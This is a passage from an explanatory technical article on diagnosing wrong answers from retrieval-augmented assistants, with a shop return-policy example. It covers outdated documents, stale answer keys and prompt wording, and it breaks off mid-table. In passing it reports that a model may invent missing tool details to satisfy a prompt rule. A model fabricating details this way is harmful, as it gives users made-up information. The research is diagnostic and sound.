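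This seems to contradict ReDeEP, where the errors came from too little use of the passages, but the two groups studied different kinds of errors. Sun and colleagues studied departures from accurate passages, as in history (a). Guo and colleagues studied wrong answers when some of the passages were distractions, which is closer to history (b). Heavy use of the context is therefore a good sign only if the context is good, and an activation score cannot be used to determine whether it is.

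A classifier trained on the graphs detected wrong answers 11.53 percent more accurately, on average, than the model did when judging its own answers. Self-judgment is a weak baseline, and the classifier doesn't identify the cause of the errors it finds. The researchers also tried to correct the pattern directly. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between the words of the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they increased the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, or about 34 more right answers. This supports the idea that the pattern causes some of the errors, but the researchers had based the changes on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

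Activations can also be misleading, because a small change in them is not evidence that a model ignored a passage. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compared the activations of three larger models with and without a document. Relevant documents changed the activations little, even on questions that the model got wrong without a document. Random documents changed them a great deal, usually because the model was about to decline to answer. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model already knows and often fail to influence it on hard questions. Yet on one dataset, a relevant document allowed Gemma3-27B to answer 65 percent of the questions that it had got wrong without one, so it must have used the text in many of those cases.

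Activations can also help explain unfaithful citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied single activations from one run into the other to see which changed the model's tendency to cite. This tendency depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The activation at the answer itself was not among the most influential. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that citing relies partly on a separate process from answering, although the study covered only one model and mostly very simple questions.

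### Why the old page and the phone page look the same

All these methods identify which text influenced the answer, but they don't show whether that text was correct, up to date or what the developer wanted the model to use.

For the shop assistant, removing the passage separates history (a) from (b) and (c). In (a), the context holds the current laptop page, which gives 14 days, so removing it should make "30 days" more likely or leave it unchanged. In (b) and (c), removing the page should make "30 days" much less likely. But the phone page in (b) and the old laptop page in (c) would get the same kind of score, just as they shared the credit equally in the worked example. The general terms of sale in (d) would also get a high score. In (e), there is no passage to remove, so the answer looks as if it came from memory.

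If every passage scores low in (a), we still can't tell whether the model remembered the shop's old policy or made the number up, just as we couldn't tell from paraphrasing.

A developer can learn more by opening the page with the highest score. The phone page is obviously the wrong one, but the old laptop page covers the right product and answers the customer's question. Unless it has a date, nothing on it shows that the policy has changed.

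## Testing for outdated information with dated evidence

To show that an answer is outdated, a developer needs to know when the information was valid and when the customer asked. The outdated information can be in the model's weights, a retrieved document, or the answer key, and each needs a different fix. If it is in the weights, the developer usually needs to give the model a current document. If it is in a retrieved document, the developer needs to clean up the document collection. If only the answer key is outdated, the assistant doesn't need to be fixed.

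### Old facts in the weights

Asking a question closed-book (without documents) shows which answer comes from the model's weights. If that answer is wrong, the developer can compare it with a dated list of formerly correct answers. A match suggests that the model learned an old fact, while an answer that was never correct is more likely to be fabricated.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) built such lists from Wikidata, a public database that often records when someone took up and left a position. Their 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts, such as who coached a team, led a government or owned a company, and each question asks about a particular year. They count a fact as changed if the right answer in April 2026 differs from the one at the model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

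Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since then. Someone asks two models who coaches the team in 2026.

| Model's cutoff | Answer | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct | The fact has not changed since the cutoff, and the answer is right |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism | The fact has not changed since the cutoff, but the model names an earlier coach |
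| 2022 | A | Stale recall | The fact has changed, and the model names a coach who had left before the cutoff |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current | The fact has changed, and the model names the coach at the cutoff |
| 2022 | D, who never coached the team | Confabulation | The fact has changed, and the answer matches nobody on the timeline |

"Confabulation" has a different meaning here from the one Kim and colleagues gave it, which depended on paraphrases and not on dates.

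A wrong answer about a fact that has changed is not necessarily the old answer. Across the six models tested, only 14 to 48 percent of the wrong answers in the last three categories named an earlier holder. The rest matched no holder listed in Wikidata, though some may still be old answers, because Wikidata has gaps and the matching software can miss variants of a name.

A match can also be a lucky guess. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to account for this. Each question has five options: one follows the current guideline, one follows the outdated guideline, two follow neither, and one is "I do not know". A model that only guesses should choose the outdated option about as often as either of the two that follow neither guideline, so choosing it clearly more often suggests outdated knowledge. This works less well for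 the shop, because 30 days is a more typical return period than most false alternatives.

### A signal inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues also looked for signs of outdated knowledge in the models' activations. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probe used activations from one layer at the start of the model's answer to predict whether the fact in question had changed since the cutoff. They tested it on facts it had not seen in training. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have predicted many of the labels from the year alone.

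Depending on the model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of untruth averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

If the cutoff dates are right, a model cannot have read about a change that happened later, so the probe must use something that predicts change. Some positions get new holders often, but a formula based on how often each fact had changed before the cutoff reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. The probe worked better for facts that appear often with dates in a large collection of training text. The researchers also asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons, but part of that difference may come from the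 probes, because each model had its own, trained on labels for its own cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues trained another probe to separate outdated answers (stale recalls) from invented ones (confabulations). It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, but some of these figures rest on very few examples, since one Qwen model produced only 18 stale recalls. The probe's training also left out answers that were still right at the model's cutoff. The shop's developer would care about that case, because a model trained on data up to 2025 would have learned 30 days as the current policy.

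The same experiments help explain why outdated and invented answers look alike from outside. The researchers measured how much each feed-forward block in the model contributed to the word it produced. The pattern across layers was nearly the same for both kinds of answer, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.997. Outdated answers also tend to be confident, and a detector set to flag the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55 percent of them.

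For now, the probe for changed facts is more useful for choosing which answers to check than for explaining a particular error. In a simulation where the system could look up 20 percent of the questions, using the probe to choose them caught 63 percent of the outdated answers, compared with 45 percent when using uncertainty about the first word. All six models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

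### When an old document replaces a right answer

A model can know the current answer and still give an old one because it received an old document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. There are 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had made judges defer to federal agencies for four decades.

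Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the superseded answer and a short dated text for each. The model first answers without a document, then with the outdated text. An answer counts as poisoned only if it was right without the document and is no longer right with it:

Poisoning rate = (questions answered correctly alone but not with the outdated document) / (questions answered correctly alone)

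This definition leaves out errors that the model would have made even without documents. Without them, GPT-4o correctly answered every question about older medical reversals, but only 76 percent of the questions about recent ones. The older questions may also have been easier.

The next table shows the results for medical questions that two small models could answer without the supplied text. In the neutral condition, the prompt only introduced the text as retrieved documentation from a given year. In the other condition, the prompt also included an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

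| Model | Questions | Poisoned, neutral prompt | Poisoned, told to follow the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 16 (30%) | 35 (66%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 19 (37%) | 38 (75%) |

The figures from neutral prompts better measure whether a model can recognize old advice. When the prompt tells the model to follow the document, the rates are higher partly because the model is following its developer's instructions. Those errors are as much a result of taking the instructions too literally as of outdated information.

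Developers have a good reason to write that instruction, though. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the instruction but supplied the current document, six models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, fixing almost every answer they had got wrong without a document. A prompt that made the model distrust its documents could prevent these corrections.

Poisoning rates also varied by subject. With the instruction, the rates across four open models ranged from 66 to 91 percent in medicine, 20 to 62 percent in law, 41 to 54 percent for platform policies and 17 to 35 percent for software. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

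GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, knew more of the answers, getting 92 to 100 percent of the questions right without documents, but outdated information still misled it. A single outdated text overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on platform policies. This test apparently also used the instruction to follow the document, so it does not show how GPT-5.5 would behave with a neutral prompt.

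History (c) would probably not count as poisoning. The shop's model is unlikely to have learned a policy from March 2026 in training, so it would answer the question wrongly without documents, and the case would be excluded from the calculation. The developer can still use half of the experiment by asking the question once with the old laptop page and once with the new one, changing nothing else.

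### Why a date is not enough

That comparison cannot show whether a model takes account of dates, because the old and new documents recommend different things. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the old document, the question and two answer options twice. Only the stated date of the question changed, from before the reversal in one version to after it in the other.

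If R(valid) is the share of old answers when the document still applied and R(expired) is the share after it had stopped applying, the gap is

G = R(valid) − R(expired)

The gap is 1 if a model always switches from the old answer to the current one, and 0 if it ignores the date. Two further versions of the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

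| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched from the old answer to the current one in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone. When given a stated expiry, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

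Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have trouble working out from dates whether evidence still applies, but the low scores reflect missing information at least as much as poor reasoning. A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2026, and nothing in the prompt showed that this one did not. To switch correctly, the model had to remember when the advice changed. Whatever the cause of the low scores, a document needs an expiry date or a link to its replacement, because its publication date doesn't show whether it is still valid.

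Asking the model whether a document is outdated is a poor substitute. On the medical texts, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled only one outdated text as superseded and called 76 uncertain. Recognizing the outdated texts didn't prevent Llama from making errors either. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions that it could answer without the document.

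Dates are more useful when the model receives several versions and can compare them. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested this with 144 questions about facts that change often. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 percent correctly when it received only pages with the right answer, and 64.6 percent when up to 20 outdated pages were added. Accuracy fell much less than in the experiments with a single outdated document, although those used different questions and models. Swapping the dates of the current and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, so the model was using the dates to choose between them.

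### Ranking newer documents higher

Retrieval often fails to make this choice for the model, because a search based on meaning barely distinguishes two versions of a page. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 to 60 days, where both versions are almost equally similar to a question about it. The shop's two laptop pages would have the same problem.

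Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four documents most similar to the question and gives each a new score:

Score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text explicitly mentions that one version replaces another, and 0 otherwise. For each question, the index held one current and two outdated documents. The table shows the percentage of poisoned answers before and after re-ranking.

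| Subject | Model | With correct dates | With no dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | 64 → 54 | 67 → 66 |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70 → 61 | 75 → 71 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 61 → 56 | 60 → 58 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62 → 53 | 49 → 51 |

Correct dates reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four subjects and did worse than a search that ignores dates.

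More than half of the answers were still poisoned with correct dates, which may be partly because of how the formula scales recency. If an index covers 2000 to 2025, two versions from 2023 and 2025 differ in recency by only 0.08, which adds 0.04 to the newer one's score. The old version still ranks higher if its similarity to the question is more than 0.08 greater, because the formula also halves similarity. Two versions from the same year get the same recency score, so the formula would not help the shop if it had last edited the old laptop page in January 2026.

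A stronger preference for new documents would cause other errors, because the newest page is not always the one that applies. If the shop updated its phone page in April, that page would be newer than the right laptop page. When Hu and colleagues replaced about half of the outdated pages with pages on closely related questions, many of them newer than the right one, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell further, to 55.6 percent. A page can also get a new date without any new information. If an employee corrects a typo in the old laptop page, the software may record the page as new.

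A more direct solution is to remove expired documents before ranking. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe a commercial system for Chinese official rules that stores each document's effective dates, region and replacements in separate fields and searches only the versions that apply to the question. On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, it scored 97.7, while a hosted search service without these rules scored 88.1. The company was comparing its own product with an alternative, and the two systems also used different retrievers and language models, so the version rules may explain only part of the gap. Filtering can also remove the right document if one of its dates is wrong. The system therefore excludes a document only when it rates the extracted dates as reliable, and otherwise just changes the document's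 rank.

### Answer keys that mark current answers wrong

Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key is outdated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used sets of factual questions against search results from July 2025. One key lists China as the country with the largest population, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

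They examined only time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. They calculated the share for which the answer key differs from the current answer, and the share for which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong under the key. The second column of figures shows the range across eight models.

| Question set | Released | Key outdated | Current answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
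| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

The exact figures are doubtful. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, about one in ten did not match the search evidence. The BoolQ figure is especially suspicious, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and even random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini supposedly gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key, but it had also extracted those current answers from the search results, which may have favoured it. Outdated keys are still a real problem, and they affect models with newer knowledge more.

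BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues took the share of answers that matched current facts and subtracted the share that matched BoolQ's answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was +2.7 percentage points without the passages and −12.2 with them. The model moved towards the old answers because it read old passages, and the old key counted those answers as correct.

An outdated answer key can therefore make an improvement look like a fault and lead a developer to undo it. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on newer medical guidelines. Every updated model then scored lower than the original on a set of lung cancer questions with an outdated key.

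The test for outdated information is to find out what the right answer was on the date the question refers to. Hu and colleagues do this by hand before blaming any part of a system. Changed facts caused 86 percent of the errors they found in the answer keys. The answer had changed in 76 percent of the errors, and the cited page no longer supported the answer in another 10 percent.

Automatic graders for agents need the same check. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) changes the data in AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The original graders then marked correct behaviour as failure. The researchers wrote new graders and checked 691 task definitions against the data before and after the change. All were valid for the old data, and none accepted an outdated result afterwards. The shop's developer could test a grader in the same way, by checking that it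 accepts "30 days" for a question asked in February and rejects it for one asked in March.

Correcting the key may not be enough if an LLM grades the answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that LLM judges were less accurate when the reference answer contradicted what they had learned in training. A judge with outdated knowledge may therefore reject a current answer that matches the key. The risk is greatest for well-known public facts and small for one shop's return policy.

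Benchmark developers can partly prevent answer keys from going out of date when they write the questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of models' knowledge in which every question either asks about a fact that does not change or includes a date, such as who was US president in 1995. This helps keep the answer key valid, but such questions can't show whether an assistant keeps up with changes. For questions whose answers do change, *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) proposes classifying them by how often their answers are likely to change, which would help developers decide which ones to recheck first.

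### Which records settle the cause

Reviewers easily mistake an outdated answer for a fabricated one because they check it against current facts, which contradict both a return period that applied until February and one that never existed. If the shop has overwritten the old page, a reviewer who searches the website for a 30-day limit on laptops will find nothing and may conclude that the model made it up. But the reply in history (c) repeats the page the model received, so it is completely faithful to that page.

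Checking where the page came from does not help either. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that a revoked policy passes every check of its origin, because it really is the organization's own document. The software has to check whether the document is still valid at the moment it is read. To reconstruct this afterwards, the developer needs three records:

| Record | Entry for history (c) | What it establishes |
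|---|---|---|
| Date of the question | 10 March 2026 | The right answer was 14 days |
| Version the model received | Laptop returns, version 1 | The model had a text that gives 30 days |
| Validity of that version | Until 28 February 2026 | The text had expired when the customer asked |

If the customer had asked on 20 February, the same reply from the same page would have been right. The log should contain the page's text or a permanent version number, because a link may now lead to the new page. Some shops apply a new return period only to later purchases, in which case the date of purchase also matters.

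These records show that the page was out of date, but not why the model received it. To find out, the developer needs the date the software last built the search index. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of how systems cope with changing data, records this date and the date of the question, and calls the gap between them the cache age. If the shop's software built its index on 25 February, the retriever could not have found the new laptop page, and the developer should update the index. If it built the index on 5 March with both pages in it, the retriever chose the wrong version, and a filter for expired pages would help more.

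The order of the checks affects the label here too. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) first checks whether the right fact was in the context and, if it was not, labels the error a retrieval failure. It checks for an outdated version only after that. By that rule, (c) is always a retrieval failure, even if the new page was never in the index.

A second run can confirm the diagnosis. Hu and colleagues ask the question again with only the correct pages. If the model still answers incorrectly, it cannot use those pages properly. If it answers correctly, they add the other retrieved pages, and an error that then returns comes from the added pages. In (c), the developer would supply the new laptop page and expect "14 days".

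The records are less helpful if the log contains no old page. The model's cutoff can rule out that it remembered a policy the shop published later, but this shop's 30-day policy was public before March 2026, so the developer may never find out whether the model remembered it or guessed. If the model had the current page in its context, as in (a), the fix either way is to make it use that page.

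## Varying the prompt to find faults in its wording

In history (d), the assistant accurately quotes the shop's current general terms of sale, so a developer who checks the source and its dates will find nothing wrong. The fault is in the instruction to use those terms, and they can show this by changing the instruction and asking the question again.

### Changing only the specification

The specification is the part of the prompt that tells the model what a good answer must do. The test has four steps:

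1. Write down the requirement that the wrong answer failed to meet.
2. Check whether the prompt states it.
3. Run the question several times with the original prompt and several times with a version that states the requirement. Keep the model, its settings, the document collection and the question the same.
4. Compare how often each version gives the right answer.

If stating the missing requirement fixes the output, the prompt was at fault. This test works only if the added sentence doesn't contain the answer. Adding "customers have 14 days to return a laptop", for example, would correct the reply whatever had caused the error. A rephrasing that adds no information is also worth trying. If it fixes the output just as well, the missing requirement was not the reason for the error.

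A prompt can fail to produce the intended answer in three ways, shown here with the shop assistant.

| Case | Instruction in the prompt | At fault | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | "Answer questions about returns from our documents." | Prompt | Adds that a product's own page overrides the general terms |
| Wrong requirement, obeyed | "Quote the general terms of sale." | Prompt | Replaces the instruction |
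| Clear requirement, ignored | "If a product's own page gives a return period, use it." | Model | Has nothing to add |

A faulty requirement in a prompt can produce errors that look like fabrication. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a rule that the model must call a tool before it replies. If the user hasn't supplied the details the tool needs, the model may invent them to satisfy the rule. OpenAI recommends adding a sentence that tells the model to ask for missing details.

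Models also often fail to follow clear requirements. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 business queries, with relevant passages and detailed rules on content, format, tone and procedure. An LLM judge counted 660 violations for the best model, GPT-5, an average of more than one per reply, and 1,330 for the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model complies. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on prompts with similar aims but subtle differences, and performance fell by up to 61.8 percent.

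When a model ignores an instruction, a developer should first check whether another instruction in the prompt contradicts it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 tends to follow whichever of two conflicting instructions is closer to the end of the prompt.

### How often models guess what the prompt leaves out

Omitted requirements are hard to notice because models often meet them anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *What Prompts Don't Say*. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, an LLM's suggestions and errors in model outputs. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important.

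Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20 requirements, so each requirement was stated in some prompts and missing from others. Short programs and LLM judges checked the outputs against all 20. The LLM judges agreed with human checkers 95.6 percent of the time.

On average, the three models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. Still, in 41.1 percent of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did best on unstated requirements about format (70.7 percent) and worst on those that apply only under certain conditions (22.9 percent), such as a warning about bad weather. The shop's rule is also conditional, since it applies only if the product has its own return period.

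These guesses were less stable than responses to stated requirements. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the requirement was unstated. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, the rate at which the model met a requirement fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to write product descriptions that readers could skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have seen the output get worse without any change to the prompt.

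Models follow long lists of requirements less reliably, which limits how much stating everything in the prompt can help. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percent.

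This supports leaving out requirements that the model already meets, but it is a poor reason to leave out one that the model misses. Even if the models had met every stated requirement, a drop of 22.6 points would put their success on unstated ones at 77.4 percent, still below the results for the long lists. Yang and colleagues also tried software that searches for the best subset of requirements to state. It shortened prompts with 19 requirements by 41 to 45 percent and raised Llama's average success over all 20 requirements by 3.8 percent.

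The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. GPT-5 broke 41 percent fewer rules than GPT-4o in tests by Tripathi and colleagues. The researchers also assembled the prompts themselves, so the figures may not apply to prompts that developers have refined over months.

### Guesses that look like ordinary answers

A question can also lack information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 142 factual questions, one complete and one without the name or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers tested five models with publicly available weights on both versions, using the same answer key.

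The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 percent of the incomplete questions. Their error rate was 52.0 percent on the incomplete questions they did answer, compared with 39.1 percent on the complete questions they answered. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the complete version in 97 cases and only on the incomplete version in 20.

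Removing information should not correct an answer, so most of the 20 cases in the other direction were probably accidents of wording. If such accidents are equally common in both directions, about a fifth of the 97 apparent improvements were accidental too. One corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that the prompt was at fault, and a developer who runs the specification-change test should try the new wording on several similar questions.

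Only 5.7 percent of the answers to incomplete questions warned the user by mentioning an assumption or the missing context. Expressions of doubt appeared in 27.3 percent of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The prompt's instruction to give accurate and concise answers may have made the models less likely to ask questions or explain their assumptions.

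The study's two raters marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they agreed on all 19 such replies that both rated. Sadi and colleagues later changed 247 labels to "abstained". A developer whose grading software accepts only "right" and "wrong" will make the same mistake and may end up training or prompting the assistant to guess.

### Consistent misreadings

A model might interpret an unclear prompt differently from one run to the next. Several methods for detecting unclear prompts therefore run the same task repeatedly and flag the prompt if the results differ.

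In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption on programming tasks. They had three models write ten programs for each task and ran the programs on the same test inputs. If all ten behaved identically and were wrong, they called the result a detrimental semantic collapse. This happened on more than 10 percent of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and on 18 to 32 percent of those in LiveCodeBench, which uses harder problems from programming competitions.

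One MBPP task asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The tests show that the task's author wanted the largest whole number, but the description doesn't include this requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing programs that returned the largest number, including decimals. Because the programs agreed with each other, a method that looks for disagreement between them would not detect the fault in the description.

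The figures count consistent errors of every kind, and some of these tasks may be clearly worded. Wording clearly matters on MBPP, where the rate rose to between 23 and 55 percent when Richter and Papadakis used ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. On LiveCodeBench, making the descriptions less complete hardly changed the rate, so the 32 percent there is probably due more to difficult problems than to unclear wording.

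Running the task more times is a slow way to find other readings of the prompt. A reading that the model chooses a quarter of the time still has about a 6 percent chance of not appearing in ten independent runs. A developer needs about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a reading that the model chooses 1 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini on MBPP, going from 10 to 25 runs lowered the rate of consistent errors only from 11.1 to 8.5 percent. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered it from 15.1 to 10.3 percent.

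The researchers also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree. On the ambiguous version of MBPP, asking raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, compared with 75.8 percent on the original descriptions. Across five sets of unclear tasks, the system gave a wrong solution without asking a question in 11 to 50 percent of cases.

The paraphrase test can also fail when every rewording leaves out the same requirement. The model can then misread all of them in the same way, and the developer may conclude that it lacks the knowledge to answer. The specification-change test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's answers disagreeing, but it requires the developer to know what the prompt should have said.

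### Agents that can ask

Agents have another way to deal with a missing requirement, which is to ask the user. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, ran the specification-change test in reverse. They started with tasks that agents could complete at least partly, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran each task several times. They then sorted the shortened tasks by result:

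- **Outcome-critical:** the agent fails every time.
- **Divergent:** the agent sometimes succeeds, and the results differ between runs.
- **Benign:** the agent succeeds every time, so it must have inferred the missing information.
- **New task:** the agent always completes a different but valid task.

The last group contains the purest literal compliance failures. If the original request was to find all users aged 18 to 34 and the shortened one is to find all users, an agent that returns everyone has followed the prompt exactly. Pu and colleagues removed these tasks from their benchmark because a reader could no longer tell from the shortened instructions that anything was missing.

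In a second round, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was an LLM that knew the missing details. The next table shows the results on 100 shortened tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how agents choose and use tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Success with full instructions | Success with shortened instructions | Success when able to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
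|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Supplying the missing detail fixed many of the failed tasks, which is good evidence that the shortened instructions had caused those failures. None of the models recovered fully, partly because they didn't always ask or asked about the wrong thing. The fall from 100 to 47 percent doesn't show how harmful missing information usually is, because the researchers deliberately made half of these tasks outcome-critical.

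Asking more often was not always better. An LLM judge found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions. On a set of software repairs, however, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and its success rate did not rise.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether an agent asks questions. When the prompt described the user as very busy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 runs and completed less of the work than when the prompt described the user as waiting to help, where it asked 266. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas removing the detail entirely sometimes led them to ask about it.

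### A new model and an unchanged prompt

A developer may first discover a fault in a prompt after changing the model. OpenAI warns that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which tended to infer what the developer wanted. Prompts written for other models may therefore stop working. OpenAI says that adding one clear sentence is almost always enough to correct the behaviour. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an instruction too unclear for such a model.

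Anthropic gave a similar warning when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Earlier models had interpreted some instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one took them literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* adds that the model does not extend an instruction from one item to others or infer requests the user did not make, and *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the same behaviour. These are the companies' own descriptions, but they fit the finding by Yang and colleagues that updates are riskier for requirements a prompt leaves unstated.

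Anthropic gives an example from code review, where a model looks for bugs in a program. Suppose the prompt says to report only serious problems, and a test program contains 20 known bugs, eight of them serious. An older model finds 12 bugs and reports them all, despite the instruction. A newer model finds 18 and reports only the eight serious ones. The measured share of bugs found falls from 60 to 40 percent, although the newer model found more. To check whether the instruction caused the drop, the developer can tell the newer model to report every bug and run the test again.

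Either going back to the previous model or correcting the prompt restores the old score here. The convention of looking for the smallest successful change doesn't settle whether to blame the model or the prompt. It makes more sense to blame the prompt, since the older model scored well only because it disobeyed an instruction that the developer didn't mean. Keeping the old model would also leave the fault in place for the next upgrade.

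### Should a capable model work out what the developer meant?

When a model follows a badly worded instruction literally, the model is arguably at fault as well as the prompt. A competent employee told to quote the general terms might remember that laptops have their own rules, or at least check. Developers also cannot state every requirement, and the results for long lists suggest that they should not try.

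The objection is strongest when the context shows what the developer wanted. If the assistant had received both the general terms and a laptop page headed "exception to our general terms", a good reply would mention the exception or ask which rule applies. But a model cannot infer a rule from material it doesn't have. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. The same check helps to find the cause of a wrong answer. If a careful outsider with the same material would have made the same mistake, the fault is in the prompt.

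Inferring intent can also cause errors. A model that overrides instructions whenever it suspects the developer meant something else will sometimes override correct ones. For this reason, Anthropic offers two opposite sample instructions, one to infer the most useful action and go ahead when the user's intent is unclear, and the other to make changes only when the user clearly asks for them. Different products need different behaviour, which developers can choose in the prompt.

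### Testing the shop's prompt

The retrieval and faithfulness scores could not distinguish history (d) from a retrieval failure, because the model had not received the laptop page in either case. A developer can tell the two apart by changing the instruction and the page separately. The table shows the answers to expect in (d).

| Instruction | General terms only | General terms and laptop page |
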